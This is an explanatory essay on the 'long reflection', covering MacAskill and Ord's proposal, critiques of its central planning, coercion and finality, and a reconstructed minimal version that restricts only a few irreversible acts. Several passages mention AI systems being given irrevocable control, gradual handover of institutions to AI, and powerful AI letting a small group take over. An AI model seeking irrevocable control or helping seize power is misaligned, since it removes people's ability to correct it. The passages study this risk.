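# Liberal and decentralized versions of the long reflection

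## What the long reflection is and why critics call it illiberal

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before taking steps it cannot undo. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea at Oxford. Both helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their time and money. They also defend longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The wiki entry *Long reflection* collects proposed lengths for the period ranging from "centuries (or more)" to a million years.

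Critics object that the long reflection would need a central planner, considerable coercion and a verdict that binds everyone afterwards. Defenders can answer by proposing a looser version, parts of which already appear in the early texts, often within a sentence or two of the passages that alarm the critics.

### The proposal as first stated

MacAskill described the long reflection in January 2018, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. It would begin once extinction risk had fallen to "basically zero" and people had far more technological power, intelligence and empirical understanding than they do now. They would then put off settling other star systems, or building civilisation in one particular way, and treat the question of what is valuable as a research project. MacAskill pictured ten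 billion people debating it for 10,000 years.

MacAskill thought this delay trivial compared with a future that may last billions of years, like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. The comparison understates the delay a little, since ten thousand years out of a billion is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life, but seven hours is still not long to spend choosing a career. When the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, joked that humanity should apparently turn whole planets over to academic philosophy, MacAskill granted that the conclusion sounds self-serving from a moral philosopher. But he held that it follows for anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and thinks philosophy can make some progress.

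In a second interview that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill extended the period to perhaps a million years. He said people would first reduce extinction risk almost to zero, then build a society that can reflect while keeping as many options open as possible. He thought this very unlikely because he did not expect many nations and billions of people to coordinate so carefully, but he cited the eradication of smallpox as a time when something similar had worked.

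The *Research Agenda* (2019) of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for academic work on questions raised by effective altruism, defined the long reflection as a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which civilisation dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value. The agenda listed the idea under "intergenerational governance" and left open whether humanity is ever likely to be in a situation that warrants such a period, and how anyone should implement it. Most later criticism concerns implementation.

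Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity, which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length. The phases are reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. Ord guessed that the reflection would be worth centuries or more. He added that life and progress in most areas would continue meanwhile, and compared the reflection to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields.

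MacAskill returned to the long reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and the critical forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* reproduces the main passages. They describe a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life, perhaps for many centuries, before spreading across the stars. Debate is now only part of the process, because MacAskill also wanted different societies to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them, so that people's moves would give some evidence about which societies are better. The same book argues for what he calls a morally exploratory world, in which better norms and institutions tend to prevail over time by design. His more recent term is viatopia, by which he means a society that has not yet settled what the best future is but is well placed to reach one nearly as good. In a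 passage quoted in *peterbarnett's Shortform*, he describes the long reflection as a related idea that he and Ord promoted "in the past".

### Why anyone would wait

The plan's first step is to reach existential security, which Ord defines as a place where existential risk (the risk of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia) "is low and stays low". This condition is stricter than it sounds, because the risk has to stay low throughout a long wait, and even a small risk per century adds up. If people reduced the risk to 1% per century and held it there, they could expect about 100 more centuries on average. They would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through a 10,000-year debate and no realistic chance of getting through a million-year one.

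Ord's alternative is a risk that keeps falling. If each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks never add up to more than ten percentage points, and the chance of surviving every century is about 90.5%. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk would also work if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Either way, somebody has to keep the risk low for the whole period. Ord expects this to take major changes to norms and institutions, so questions about enforcement arise even before considering space.

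The long reflection would use the safe period for thinking because present moral views probably contain serious mistakes. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally committed and ahead of his time on many issues, but still defended slavery as necessary for some people to have good things in life. Wiblin and Harris add Kant, an early proponent of universal democracy who thought women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. If the most careful thinkers of other ages missed errors this serious, people today are probably missing some too.

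Such errors do more damage when people have more power. MacAskill compared two similar moral theories: preference utilitarianism, which aims to give people what they want, and hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims to give them the best experiences. Today the two mostly recommend the same things, because what people want is roughly what improves their lives. But MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that with few technological constraints, the best arrangement of the universe might be quite different under each theory.

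Value lock-in would make an error permanent, or nearly so. MacAskill defines it as an event that causes one value system, or one set of them, "to persist for an extremely long time", as quoted in *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason. The review's examples are a world government and a dominant artificial general intelligence that executes a fixed set of rules. MacAskill also worries about early space settlement, because the first settlers' norms, laws and distribution of power might last.

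These cases are irreversible in different senses. Nobody could undo an extinction even in principle, whereas later people could in principle undo a settlement pattern across the galaxy, but perhaps only through sacrifices they could not bear. A defender who wants to restrict "irreversible acts" has to say which sense they mean, because the second covers many more acts and leaves much more to judgement.

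The chance of error is a reason to delay because of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The Global Priorities Institute states the standard result from economics that when a decision is irreversible and relevant information is on the way, it is rational to put the decision off. Suppose a plan for settling the galaxy has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Acting now has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. If people wait, find out which case they are in, and go ahead only in the good one, the expected value is 60 minus any value lost through the delay. Waiting is better as long as that loss is less than 40.

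Each step of that calculation can fail. Reflection might not produce the information. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and the present has been lucky, another thousand years might bring humanity back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. Later generations might also learn the answer and ignore it, or hold values that people today would reject, which is why the institute partly asks when to trust better-informed successors.

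The option also has to stay open. If one group launches settlement ships in year 50, everyone else's waiting may achieve very little. This last condition leads critics to call the long reflection coercive, because a worthwhile wait seems to require nearly everyone to take part.

### Two readings of the same passages

In 2018 MacAskill observed that people hold different values and may have very different views of the best future. Because he did not expect them to agree on a final goal, he looked for an intermediate one that all value systems could get behind, "kind of like this is the purpose of civilization". Read alone, that phrase sounds like a national mission statement extended to the whole species. He also wanted to lock in as little as possible, and would not commit to any one method of moral reasoning. A liberal could accept most of this as a truce between rival views, but the idea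 of ten billion people spending 10,000 years on the reflection is harder to reconcile with liberalism.

In his most quoted sentence on the subject, from a passage reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord writes that the ultimate aim is "a final answer to the question of which is the best kind of future". He immediately qualifies this by saying that the answer may be the true one, if moral questions have true answers, or else the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence is impossible, the aim becomes the best compromise between the remaining views, and an endnote considers deals in which different worldviews divide up the galaxies. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says that people can move forward before completing the process, as long as they are "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aim before each bold and potentially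 irreversible step. He does not say there whether he means irreversible in principle or only in practice. This test applies to particular decisions and is much less demanding than requiring a final answer before any action.

MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that even a very long deliberation would probably leave people with degrees of confidence in several views, not certainty in one. They might then compromise, or divide resources in proportion to their confidence in each view. He also rejected asking a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it, which he called "quite a reckless thing to do". He preferred AI systems to supply arguments while people keep making the decisions, or hand them over gradually.

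One exchange in that interview shows how far the early proposal was from ordinary liberalism. MacAskill considered dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, about a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but he hesitated because there might be a correct answer about what is valuable, and many people could miss it under such a division. A liberal would be inclined to settle for that division. MacAskill hoped instead that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge, and said that if they did not, he would doubt more that there was a fact to find. So he treats agreement as evidence, and nothing in the passage calls for imposing it. But his wish not to let people miss the answer draws the proposal back towards a common project.

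The 2022 book has the same mixture. It recommends more cultural and intellectual diversity, but in the same discussion suggests that international norms or laws might have to keep any single country from "becoming too populous", so that no culture could conquer the rest. Although the cap is meant to protect diversity, someone would have to impose it by limiting births or migration.

The statements also vary on what must wait. In the first 2018 interview, almost anything to do with moving to the stars has to wait until the reflection is over. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, people reflect before taking "any kind of drastic lock in" actions, which could cover much less. Taken together, the texts are fairly liberal about belief but vague about power. MacAskill said in both 2018 interviews that others still needed to work out the structure, and critics have mostly focused on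 that gap.

### The three charges

Some critics say the long reflection would require central planning, because somebody would have to manage the world's development so that events did not outrun the thinking. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this case in economic terms. They defend long-term liberalism, the view that markets and democracy should govern the far future too, and call the long reflection "faint-hearted" liberalism because it sounds liberal in the abstract but risks illiberalism once implemented. They argue that liberal societies grow and growth brings radical change, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before such change arrived would have to hold growth down. They would rather hand out property rights in space and let markets sort out the best use. The economist Robin Hanson objects to the amount of worldwide coordination the plan would take.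 In *Reading List Preview*, a blogger asks who Ord means by "we", suspects the answer is some kind of species-wide elite, and notes that most people alive during the Renaissance had no part in it.

Critics charge that the long reflection would require coercion because people would not wait voluntarily. Goldstein and Salib ask whether it would require bans on space colonisation and on AI development. MacAskill's earliest statement includes holding off on space colonisation but not a ban on AI, and he expected AI systems to help with the thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* asks how anyone could enforce the population cap "without atrocities" where the growth comes from births. It adds that the United States, already so powerful, might have to stop immigration at once and perhaps deport people. The usual candidate for an enforcer is a world government, which is itself a standard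 example of the lock-in that the reflection is supposed to prevent.

The charge of finality is that the reflection must end in a ruling that would then govern everyone. The blog *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that people would have to reach "The Answer once and for all" with no way to know whether they had finished or were all making the same mistake. People who had reflected for centuries might also put disagreement down to a lack of reflection, and lose sympathy for those who disagreed. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that there is a single, objectively best future. Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligent AI that does all the reflecting in an hour and returns a verdict that people reject. Either society forces people to obey, or the AI has to argue its case in public like anyone else, and may persuade nobody. MacAskill had already rejected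 handing the reflection to an AI in this way in 2018, but society would face the same choice if humans reached the verdict.

### What the reformulations change

Goldstein and Salib also point out that liberal societies have been reflecting on what is valuable, and revising their conclusions, for centuries. If the long reflection is only more of that, they are unsure what new process its proponents are proposing. A successful reformulation therefore has to drop the planner, the force and the verdict, and still involve something that liberal societies do not already do. Some of the changes below have been published, such as Ord's test for each step. Others are reconstructions of what a defender could say.

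| Part of the proposal | Early statements | Reformulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | People put off settling the stars and building civilisation in one particular way | The minimal version: people forbid or delay only a short list of acts that later people could not undo, in principle or at a bearable cost, and leave everything else free |
| Duration | One long period, from centuries to a million years | Growth and change continue, and each decision waits only as long as it needs to |
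| Participants | Humanity as a single "we" | Distributed reflection: many communities live and argue in different ways, with no central body in charge |
| Enforcement | Left open | Several powers hold one another to a few limits, without a world government |
| Ending | A final answer, or failing that a conciliation | No binding verdict; people compromise, or make moral trades that leave parties with different moral views each better off by their own lights |
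| Purpose | Finding the best future | Protecting the variety of views that the critics also want to protect |

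## Limiting the reflection to a few irreversible acts

The minimal version of the long reflection restricts only a short list of irreversible acts. Ord's book contains parts of it, and a commenter on an internet forum stated its central idea in a sentence, but the rest is a reconstruction. The minimal version is easiest to understand as an answer to Robin Hanson, who argued in 2021 that nobody could hold off irreversible change for centuries without something like a world government.

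### How ordinary change becomes irreversible

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, says that societies normally change through many small, local choices. These choices, like people's expectations and desires, are often correlated across people and over time, so they add up instead of cancelling out. Within a few decades, they often produce changes so broad and deep that people could reverse them only at enormous cost, even where reversal is possible in principle. Hanson calls this kind of change "quite common, and not at all unusual".

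Hanson gives no example, but the spread of the car would fit. One family buying a car changes very little, but when most families buy one, shops move to the edge of town, employers expect staff to drive, and builders put up suburbs far from any railway. Forty years later, going back would mean rebuilding most of a country's cities. Nobody decided on this outcome, and a cautious government could not have prevented it by forbidding any single act.

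Hanson then considers what it would take to prevent all such change for centuries. Governments can guard against what he calls "a few exceptional and localized existential risks", such as nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics, by watching a fairly small number of places and projects. To stop ordinary change, they would have to watch people's daily lives, including where they live, what they buy and how many children they have. Hanson concludes that this would require "vastly stronger and more intrusive" coordination, which would deserve to be called world government. He also fears that people would get used to the static world and never end it.

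The argument seems sound against a reflection that rules out every change people could not practically reverse, but it is less clear that any defender wants such a reflection. In the passage Hanson quotes, Ord asks for confidence only before bold and potentially irreversible actions, meaning ones that could "plausibly lock in substantial aspects" of the future. A drift towards suburbs is not an action and probably would not lock in much. A drift towards a single world language might lock in more, and it is unclear from Ord's wording whether a change nobody chose would count.

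Ord also shares some of Hanson's fear of world government. In the same passage he warns that a politically uniform world with a single point of control could increase existential risk, by leading to global totalitarianism or permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity would do better with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He is writing there about existential security, the phase before the reflection. It would be natural to apply the same rule to the reflection itself, but that is a reconstruction of his view.

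Hanson grants that people could perhaps delay change "in a few limited areas for limited times" and so think longer about especially important actions. A defender of the minimal version can accept nearly all of his argument and build on this concession. The two would still disagree about how long the delay could last, since Hanson presumably means much less than 10,000 years.

### Reversible in principle, or at a price

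Hanson's post drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter thought that a lot of the argument rested on the clause "even if they are in principle reversible". The commenter argued that a long reflection can allow very many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as a core of truth-seeking guides its long-term direction and it holds "a hard line" against changes that are irreversible even in principle. The commenter added that critiques like Hanson's suggest that advocates have not always made this clear.

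Hanson replied in the thread that reversibility depends on how much people would have to spend, and how closely they would have to coordinate, to undo a change. If there is no limit on either, he said, it is not clear that any choice is irreversible, "besides total extinction".

The rejoinder is a serious problem for the commenter's rule, because it suggests the rule would forbid almost nothing. People could in principle overthrow a totalitarian world state, or resettle a galaxy that the first arrivals had settled badly. A list containing only extinction would leave out most of the value lock-in that led MacAskill and Ord to propose the reflection. Taken literally, the rule also covers things nobody wants on the list. Every death is irreversible in principle, as far as anyone knows, and so is the loss of the last copy of a book.

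It seems better not to divide acts into two classes, reversible and irreversible. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as "a question of degree, not a binary". It proposes asking how much of an effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed their behaviour. For instance, if campaigners make an issue well known among politicians and later regret it, the politicians' interest may fade by itself. Commenters on another forum post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, picture lock-in as a landscape of valleys, where a small push gets the world out of a shallow valley and a nearly permanent lock-in is a very deep one.

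A defender who accepts this picture still needs to say how hard an act must be to reverse before people should hold off on it. The answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much would be lost by waiting.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose an act has a 20% chance of being wrong, and it gains 100 if right and loses 100 if wrong. Acting now has an expected value of 80 − 20 = 60.

Now suppose that waiting would expose half of the errors but lose 5% of all value. People then have an 80% chance of going ahead and being right, a 10% chance of going ahead and being wrong, and a 10% chance of discovering the error and calling off the act, which gains and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.95 × (80 − 10) = 66.5, which is 6.5 more than that of acting immediately.

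The result changes if people can repair an error afterwards at a loss of 5. Acting now yields 80 − 1 = 79. Waiting yields 95% of 79.5, or about 75.5, so acting now is better by about 3.5.

| If the act turns out to be wrong | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| People lose 100 and cannot repair the error | 60 | 66.5 |
| People repair the error at a cost of 5 | 79 | about 75.5 |

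The two rows differ only in the loss an error causes. With everything else fixed, waiting becomes the better choice once that loss exceeds about 38. So Hanson is right that the size of the loss is what matters, but a defender can accept this, because an act does not have to be absolutely irreversible to be worth delaying.

The same numbers are a reason to keep the list short. Delaying an irreparable act gains 6.5, and delaying a repairable one loses about 3.5. If the list includes two repairable acts for each irreparable act of the same size, the losses slightly exceed the gain. Since most of what people do is repairable, officials who added every doubtful case to be safe would soon do more harm than good.

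All of these inputs are guesses, including how often a civilisation's largest decisions are morally wrong. The forum post *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that almost every society so far has made serious moral errors, which would suggest a figure well above 20%. In the irreparable case, acting now becomes better once the chance of error falls below about 9%. That threshold is one way to quantify Ord's requirement that people be "sufficiently confident", though Ord gives no number.

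The assumption that waiting exposes half the errors is at least as doubtful. Hanson wrote in the forum thread that he lacks "great confidence" that the constraints people chose after a long reflection would improve later ages. If waiting exposed fewer than about 16% of errors, acting now would be better even in the irreparable case.

People also have to act on what they learn. If they called off only half of the acts they had found to be wrong, the advantage of waiting would shrink from 6.5 to 1.75. The researcher Lukas Gloor, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), argues that option value helps most in futures where careful, modest people are in control and willing to change course, and that most bad futures have already been averted in that case. He sees a greater danger that things "unexpectedly pass a point of no return".

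The loss from delay is the least certain input, because nobody knows how long the delay would be. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, notes that estimates have fallen from a million years in 2018 to weeks or months among some current thinkers, who expect AI to do much of the intellectual work. The loss also depends on how one measures it. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that the stars will burn for about a hundred trillion years. A million years is one part in 100 million of that, far less than 5%.

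This argument for a short list depends on people losing something by waiting. If they lost nothing, waiting would be slightly better even for repairable acts, by 79.5 to 79. For most acts, the people alive at the time lose a lot by waiting. Another commenter in the forum thread gave the example of a treatment that stops ageing. It might change society irreversibly, but the commenter thought it unrealistic to expect people to forbid lifespans beyond 120 for a thousand years while they decided. The commenter found it more plausible that people could delay technologies that are very expensive and have no clear personal benefit. So a good candidate for the list is an act where a mistake would be very hard to repair and where few people lose much by waiting.

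### Extinction and permanent world regimes

Extinction is the easiest case, since nobody would be left to repair it. The entry is still hard to word, because people rarely choose extinction but do choose acts that carry some risk of it, such as engineering a dangerous virus. If a rule banned any act with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, 10,000 acts just under the limit would still add up to a risk of about 1%, so somebody would have to keep track of the total. Existential security already requires people to keep the total risk low for as long as the reflection lasts, so this would not be a new demand.

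A permanent world regime is reversible in principle, so the commenter's hard line would not cover it. But reversing it might be extremely difficult. Foreign armies, foreign examples and refuge abroad have all helped to bring down past tyrannies, and none of these would exist under a world regime. Advanced AI could also remove a regime's need for soldiers and officials who are willing to obey, which is another weakness of tyrannies. In a November 2026 article for Forethought, a research organisation that publishes some of MacAskill's recent work, Torges discusses how unconstrained control of powerful AI could let one person or a small group take over.

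A permanent world regime is a strong candidate for postponement because hardly anyone loses by waiting for it. But people may want one in order to become safe in the first place. Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, suspects that eliminating existential risks would itself take momentous and irreversible decisions, and perhaps a global government or a dominant power. The wiki entry *Long reflection* further concludes that dividing the future into a stage for safety and a later stage for reflection may make no sense, because every gain in safety may rule out some options.

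A defender could answer that the list should forbid only permanent international authority. States could then give an international body real power over pathogens or nuclear material, as long as they kept a workable way to replace its leaders, cut its powers or dissolve it. The conflict would remain, because a body that members can dissolve provides less security than one they cannot. But the list would still forbid permanent bodies without ruling out all cooperation.

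### Powerful AI with fixed values

MacAskill objected that letting AI systems decide what is right and act on it would not keep options open. The objection applies to giving AI systems control that people cannot take back, and it does not require a ban on building AI.

A ban on powerful AI for centuries would deprive people of whatever medicines, wealth and knowledge the systems could have produced. They would lose much less if the ban covered only giving AI systems irrevocable control, because they could still use the systems and correct them. One commenter in the forum thread did suggest a moratorium of some decades on transformative AI, until the world's governments reached some consensus. The commenter thought that progress would continue more slowly and that a catastrophe might make governments willing to agree.

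One problem with the narrower ban is timing. Another forum commenter expected the question of artificial general intelligence to be settled within a century or two, before a reflection lasting centuries could have much effect. The ban on artificial general intelligence would therefore have to start now, rather than once humanity is safe.

The other is that people might hand over control without deciding to. Each transfer in the gradual handover that MacAskill suggested might be small and easy to reverse, yet the whole series could leave people unable to run their institutions without the systems. This is another case of Hanson's pattern of correlated local choices. A rule against irrevocable transfers would cover a government signing away its authority in one day, but it could easily fail to cover the same transfer spread over fifty years.

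### Settling other star systems

Space settlement is the defenders' standard example of an act that should wait. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda cites spreading to the stars as a possible "irreversible decision of immense importance". *The most important thing we'll ever do* explains the fear that settlers could copy the moral errors of their time across the universe and create enormous numbers of digital minds that have to live with those errors.

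Distance would make such errors hard to correct. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes that time and space make a central authority far harder to maintain across the galaxy than on Earth. If a settlement 1,000 light years away adopted slavery, people on Earth would not learn of it for 1,000 years and could do very little about it. Meanwhile, few people alive today would lose anything if the first ships left a century later.

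*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, however, argues that people should settle space while they reflect, partly because a society that stops expanding may get worse at thinking. A forum commenter added that waiting could itself be dangerous, because a species that stays in one planetary system is easier to wipe out if most threats are local. Defenders of waiting could reduce this risk by allowing settlements within the solar system and delaying only journeys to other stars.

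That compromise assumes that nothing decisive happens closer to Earth. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) test this assumption in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, which Forethought published in October. They ask whether the first power to build a large space industry could keep its rivals out of space. A power that did so for long enough could outgrow everyone else combined, because industry on Earth will eventually reach limits, such as warming from its own waste heat, while some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the Earth's surface.

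A leader could try to lock rivals out of space peacefully or violently. In soft lock-out, the leader takes the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon. This would add an estimated $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, or roughly 5–7% of a build costing about $1 trillion, which would not keep a determined rival out. In hard lock-out, the leader puts interceptors in orbit and destroys rivals' rockets as they take off. A system sized for today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford that, and is already pursuing a similarly capable system for missile defence. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets quickly, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth.

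Stone and colleagues give about a 10% chance that space only reflects the balance of power on Earth, about 85% that the first mover gains a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still close, and about 5% that hard lock-out leads to complete domination. These are judgements about a technology that nobody has used in this way. By contrast, one commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that whoever first began to surround the Sun with solar collectors would have a high chance of a decisive advantage, perhaps within 10 to 35 years.

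The article is about launches from Earth, but it matters for the minimal version because one power might control who leaves the planet before anyone could send settlers to other stars. A rule about those stars might then come too late. A defender of the minimal version would do better to add hard lock-out, in which one power stops others from leaving Earth, to the list of restricted acts. Waiting would harm only the power that hoped to dominate, and a 5% chance of permanent domination is large given how much would be lost. Ordinary competition in space would stay off the list, since its most likely result is a lead that others can close. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. If so, the rule would have to distinguish between owning such a weapon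 and using it.

### Who decides what counts

Ord's own examples show how easily the list could grow. In the passage that Hanson quotes, the potentially irreversible steps include genetic improvements to human biology and "giving people the freedom to adopt a stunning diversity of new biological forms". Governments could delay the second only by telling people for centuries what they may do with their own bodies, which is the kind of control that critics fear. A minimal version could let individuals choose and forbid only changes that would leave no unmodified humans. Ord does not propose this, but it would protect humanity's option to remain unmodified while restricting liberty much less.

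The example also shows a deeper problem, which is that people need some view about what is valuable to decide what is irreversible, and the reflection was meant to settle what is valuable. When people reverse a change, they restore only the parts of the past they care about. After the Second World War, Poles rebuilt Warsaw's Old Town from paintings and drawings. Someone who cares about how the streets look may think that this reversed the destruction, while someone who cares about the medieval walls will think that those are gone for good. Similarly, people who value the human species as it is will see irreversible loss in biological changes that others see as easy to adjust.

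No principled line separates irreversible acts from those that are only hard to reverse, except at extinction. A reasonable test compares the harm from an error with the harm from delay, but people with different values will weigh those harms differently. Lawmakers often draw workable lines on a continuous scale, such as speed limits and the age of majority, and can move them if they turn out to be in the wrong place. A line around irreversible acts is harder to correct, because people may discover that it is too loose only after someone has done something it should have prevented.

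MacAskill's early remarks suggest one way to limit the disagreement. He wanted people to commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as better understanding, more empathy and more cooperation. A similar rule would limit the list to acts that would be terrible on almost any view if they went wrong. Creating a permanent tyranny would easily qualify. Extinction is a little less clear because, as Gloor points out, people whose main concern is to prevent suffering have weaker reasons to make avoiding extinction their first priority.

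Someone still has to apply the rule by drawing up a list of irreversible acts. Ord writes of humanity as if it were a single coherent agent, which is useful for thinking about strategy but does not identify who could do this. If one body decided alone, it would resemble the planner that critics object to, with a smaller remit but a strong temptation to enlarge it. If states negotiated the list, each could refuse entries it disliked, which would keep the list short, but not always for good reasons. For example, the country closest to being able to lock others out of space would gain the most from leaving that act off the list.

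A negotiated list would also do almost nothing about the slow changes Hanson describes. The forum commenter accepted this as long as a core of truth-seeking survived, but that core could disappear through many small choices as schools, media and habits of argument changed over the centuries. No ban on particular acts would prevent that. Defenders of the minimal version have to accept the risk or find a way other than prohibition to keep people able and willing to notice their mistakes.

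## Growth, change and the length of the reflection

Under the minimal version, most of life goes on as before, so the economy keeps growing and society keeps changing while people reflect. In a paper from August 2026, Goldstein and Salib use a short calculation to support their objection that a long reflection would have to hold growth down.

### Two hundred years at 3%

Liberal societies grow, and growth changes how people live. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing at 3% a year would be "roughly 360 times larger" in 200 years (the figure is closer to 369). Anyone who wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for such a change would have to block "even modest growth" to keep it from happening in the meantime.

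Even modest growth compounds into a large increase over 200 years. At 2% a year, output would grow about 52-fold, and at 1% about sevenfold. To keep output from more than doubling over that time, governments would have to hold growth below about 0.35% a year. Growth on this scale transforms societies. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, when most people worked the land and could not read.

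The weak point is the assumption that the reflection has to come before any large change. During those same two centuries, people abolished legal slavery almost everywhere, and women won the vote in nearly every country that holds elections. Factories, cities and contraception all arrived before anyone had finished thinking about them. Goldstein and Salib believe that liberal societies were reflecting all along, so they can hardly think that growth prevents reflection; they object to requiring that reflection finish before large changes happen.

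Some of the idea's supporters never asked for that. Ord expected progress in most areas to continue. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who avoids the term "the long reflection" because it is not obvious that the reflection is "a distinct phase". He thinks it might be a process that continues into the deep future and takes up new questions, some of them local, as they arise.

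In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a January 2026 Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill treats growth as part of the preparation. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too, and MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability. A society that held growth down for centuries would give these up. But MacAskill does not support growth unconditionally, and he leaves open whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

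Together, these remarks suggest a reply that none of the three writers spells out. People would postpone each act on the short list until they understood it well enough, and everything else would go ahead in the meantime. They might decide whether to give AI systems irrevocable control in one century and whether to leave for the stars in another, so nobody would have to be ready for the whole society of the year 2226.

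A ban on settling other star systems would not stop growth within 200 years either. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about a thousand years to match the Sun's entire output. Waste heat would force people to move a lot of industry off the Earth long before then, so growth could continue that long only if the rule allowed settlement within the solar system.

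Growth does cause a different problem for the minimal version, because it makes the forbidden acts cheaper. Suppose the first settlement ship would cost a full year of today's world output. After 200 years of 3% annual growth, it would cost about 0.27% of a year's output. A country with one hundredth of the world economy could then pay for it by setting aside less than 3% of its income for ten years. If only a few great powers could break the rule in the first decade, a hundred countries might be able to by the end. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore suggests that a long hold on a few acts would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted, but it does not show that such a hold requires a halt to growth.

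### Whether a static world could think well

Some critics would object to a halt in growth even if everyone agreed to it. Aldred lists Larks's 2022 post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* among the main criticisms of the long reflection. Larks's central claim is that a society that held back physical progress for the sake of moral thinking would get worse at it.

Part of Larks's argument is that practical failure disciplines people's beliefs. A tribe with too many false beliefs could not hunt, an army that misunderstood the world lost, and a firm that misjudges its customers goes out of business. Larks expects the obvious objection that skill at hunting or engineering does not teach anyone what is right. The reply Larks finds most convincing is that engineers have to follow long chains of reasoning and give up ideas that fail. A society that needs engineers will respect and teach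 these habits, so its moral philosophers will have them too.

Larks also worries that if war, commerce and expansion no longer weeded out false ideas, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe, because they make believers look good, or because doubting them carries a stigma. Larks thinks this has already happened in universities, where some political ideas with little regard for truth have become more entrenched than in private firms, which lose money if they hire people for their opinions. MacAskill wanted to discourage lying and brainwashing during the reflection, but Larks thinks subtler problems are more serious, such as researchers rerunning an analysis until it gives the answer they wanted, or people dropping a line of thought because their friends would disapprove.

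Economic growth also affects politics. In a growing economy, most people can become better off over their lives without taking anything from anyone. In a static one, a person can gain only if someone else loses, so people put more effort into political fights over who gets what. Moral arguments are useful in such fights, but people who use them to win have already decided that their own side deserves more.

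The evidence for the first two claims is thin. Apart from the impression of universities, Larks mentions Japan, which closed itself to most foreigners for over two centuries without, as far as Larks knows, making any great advance. Competition has also rewarded terrible moral errors. The Atlantic slave trade was profitable, and European states fought one another for larger shares of it. The point about politics seems stronger to me, because it assumes only that people argue less honestly when every gain is someone else's loss, not that competition favours moral truth.

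Larks admits that MacAskill's text does not clearly forbid growth, and presents the static world as one natural reading of it. The objection is strongest against that reading, in which growth stops for centuries, populations are capped and nobody settles space. It mostly does not apply to a minimal version in which firms still compete and engineers still build things, and it hardly applies to a reflection that lasts a few months, because habits of thought do not decay that fast.

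It does apply to a minimal version that lasts for many thousands of years. If growth within the solar system runs out after a thousand years or so, a 10,000-year delay in settling the stars would leave people in a nearly static economy for most of that period. Settling the stars would put this off, but not for very long. Even if settlers spread at almost the speed of light, the volume they had reached would be growing by only about 0.3% a year after a thousand years, because it grows with the cube of time.

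In a comment on the post that Aldred also recommends, Lukas Gloor raised a problem that growth would not solve. People often become committed altruists out of something like desperation at the state of the world. A reflection begins only once the world is fairly safe, so people would grow up with fewer urgent causes and might form different values. Gloor did not call this good or bad, but it means that safety itself would influence what people concluded, even under the minimal version.

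### From ten thousand years to a few months

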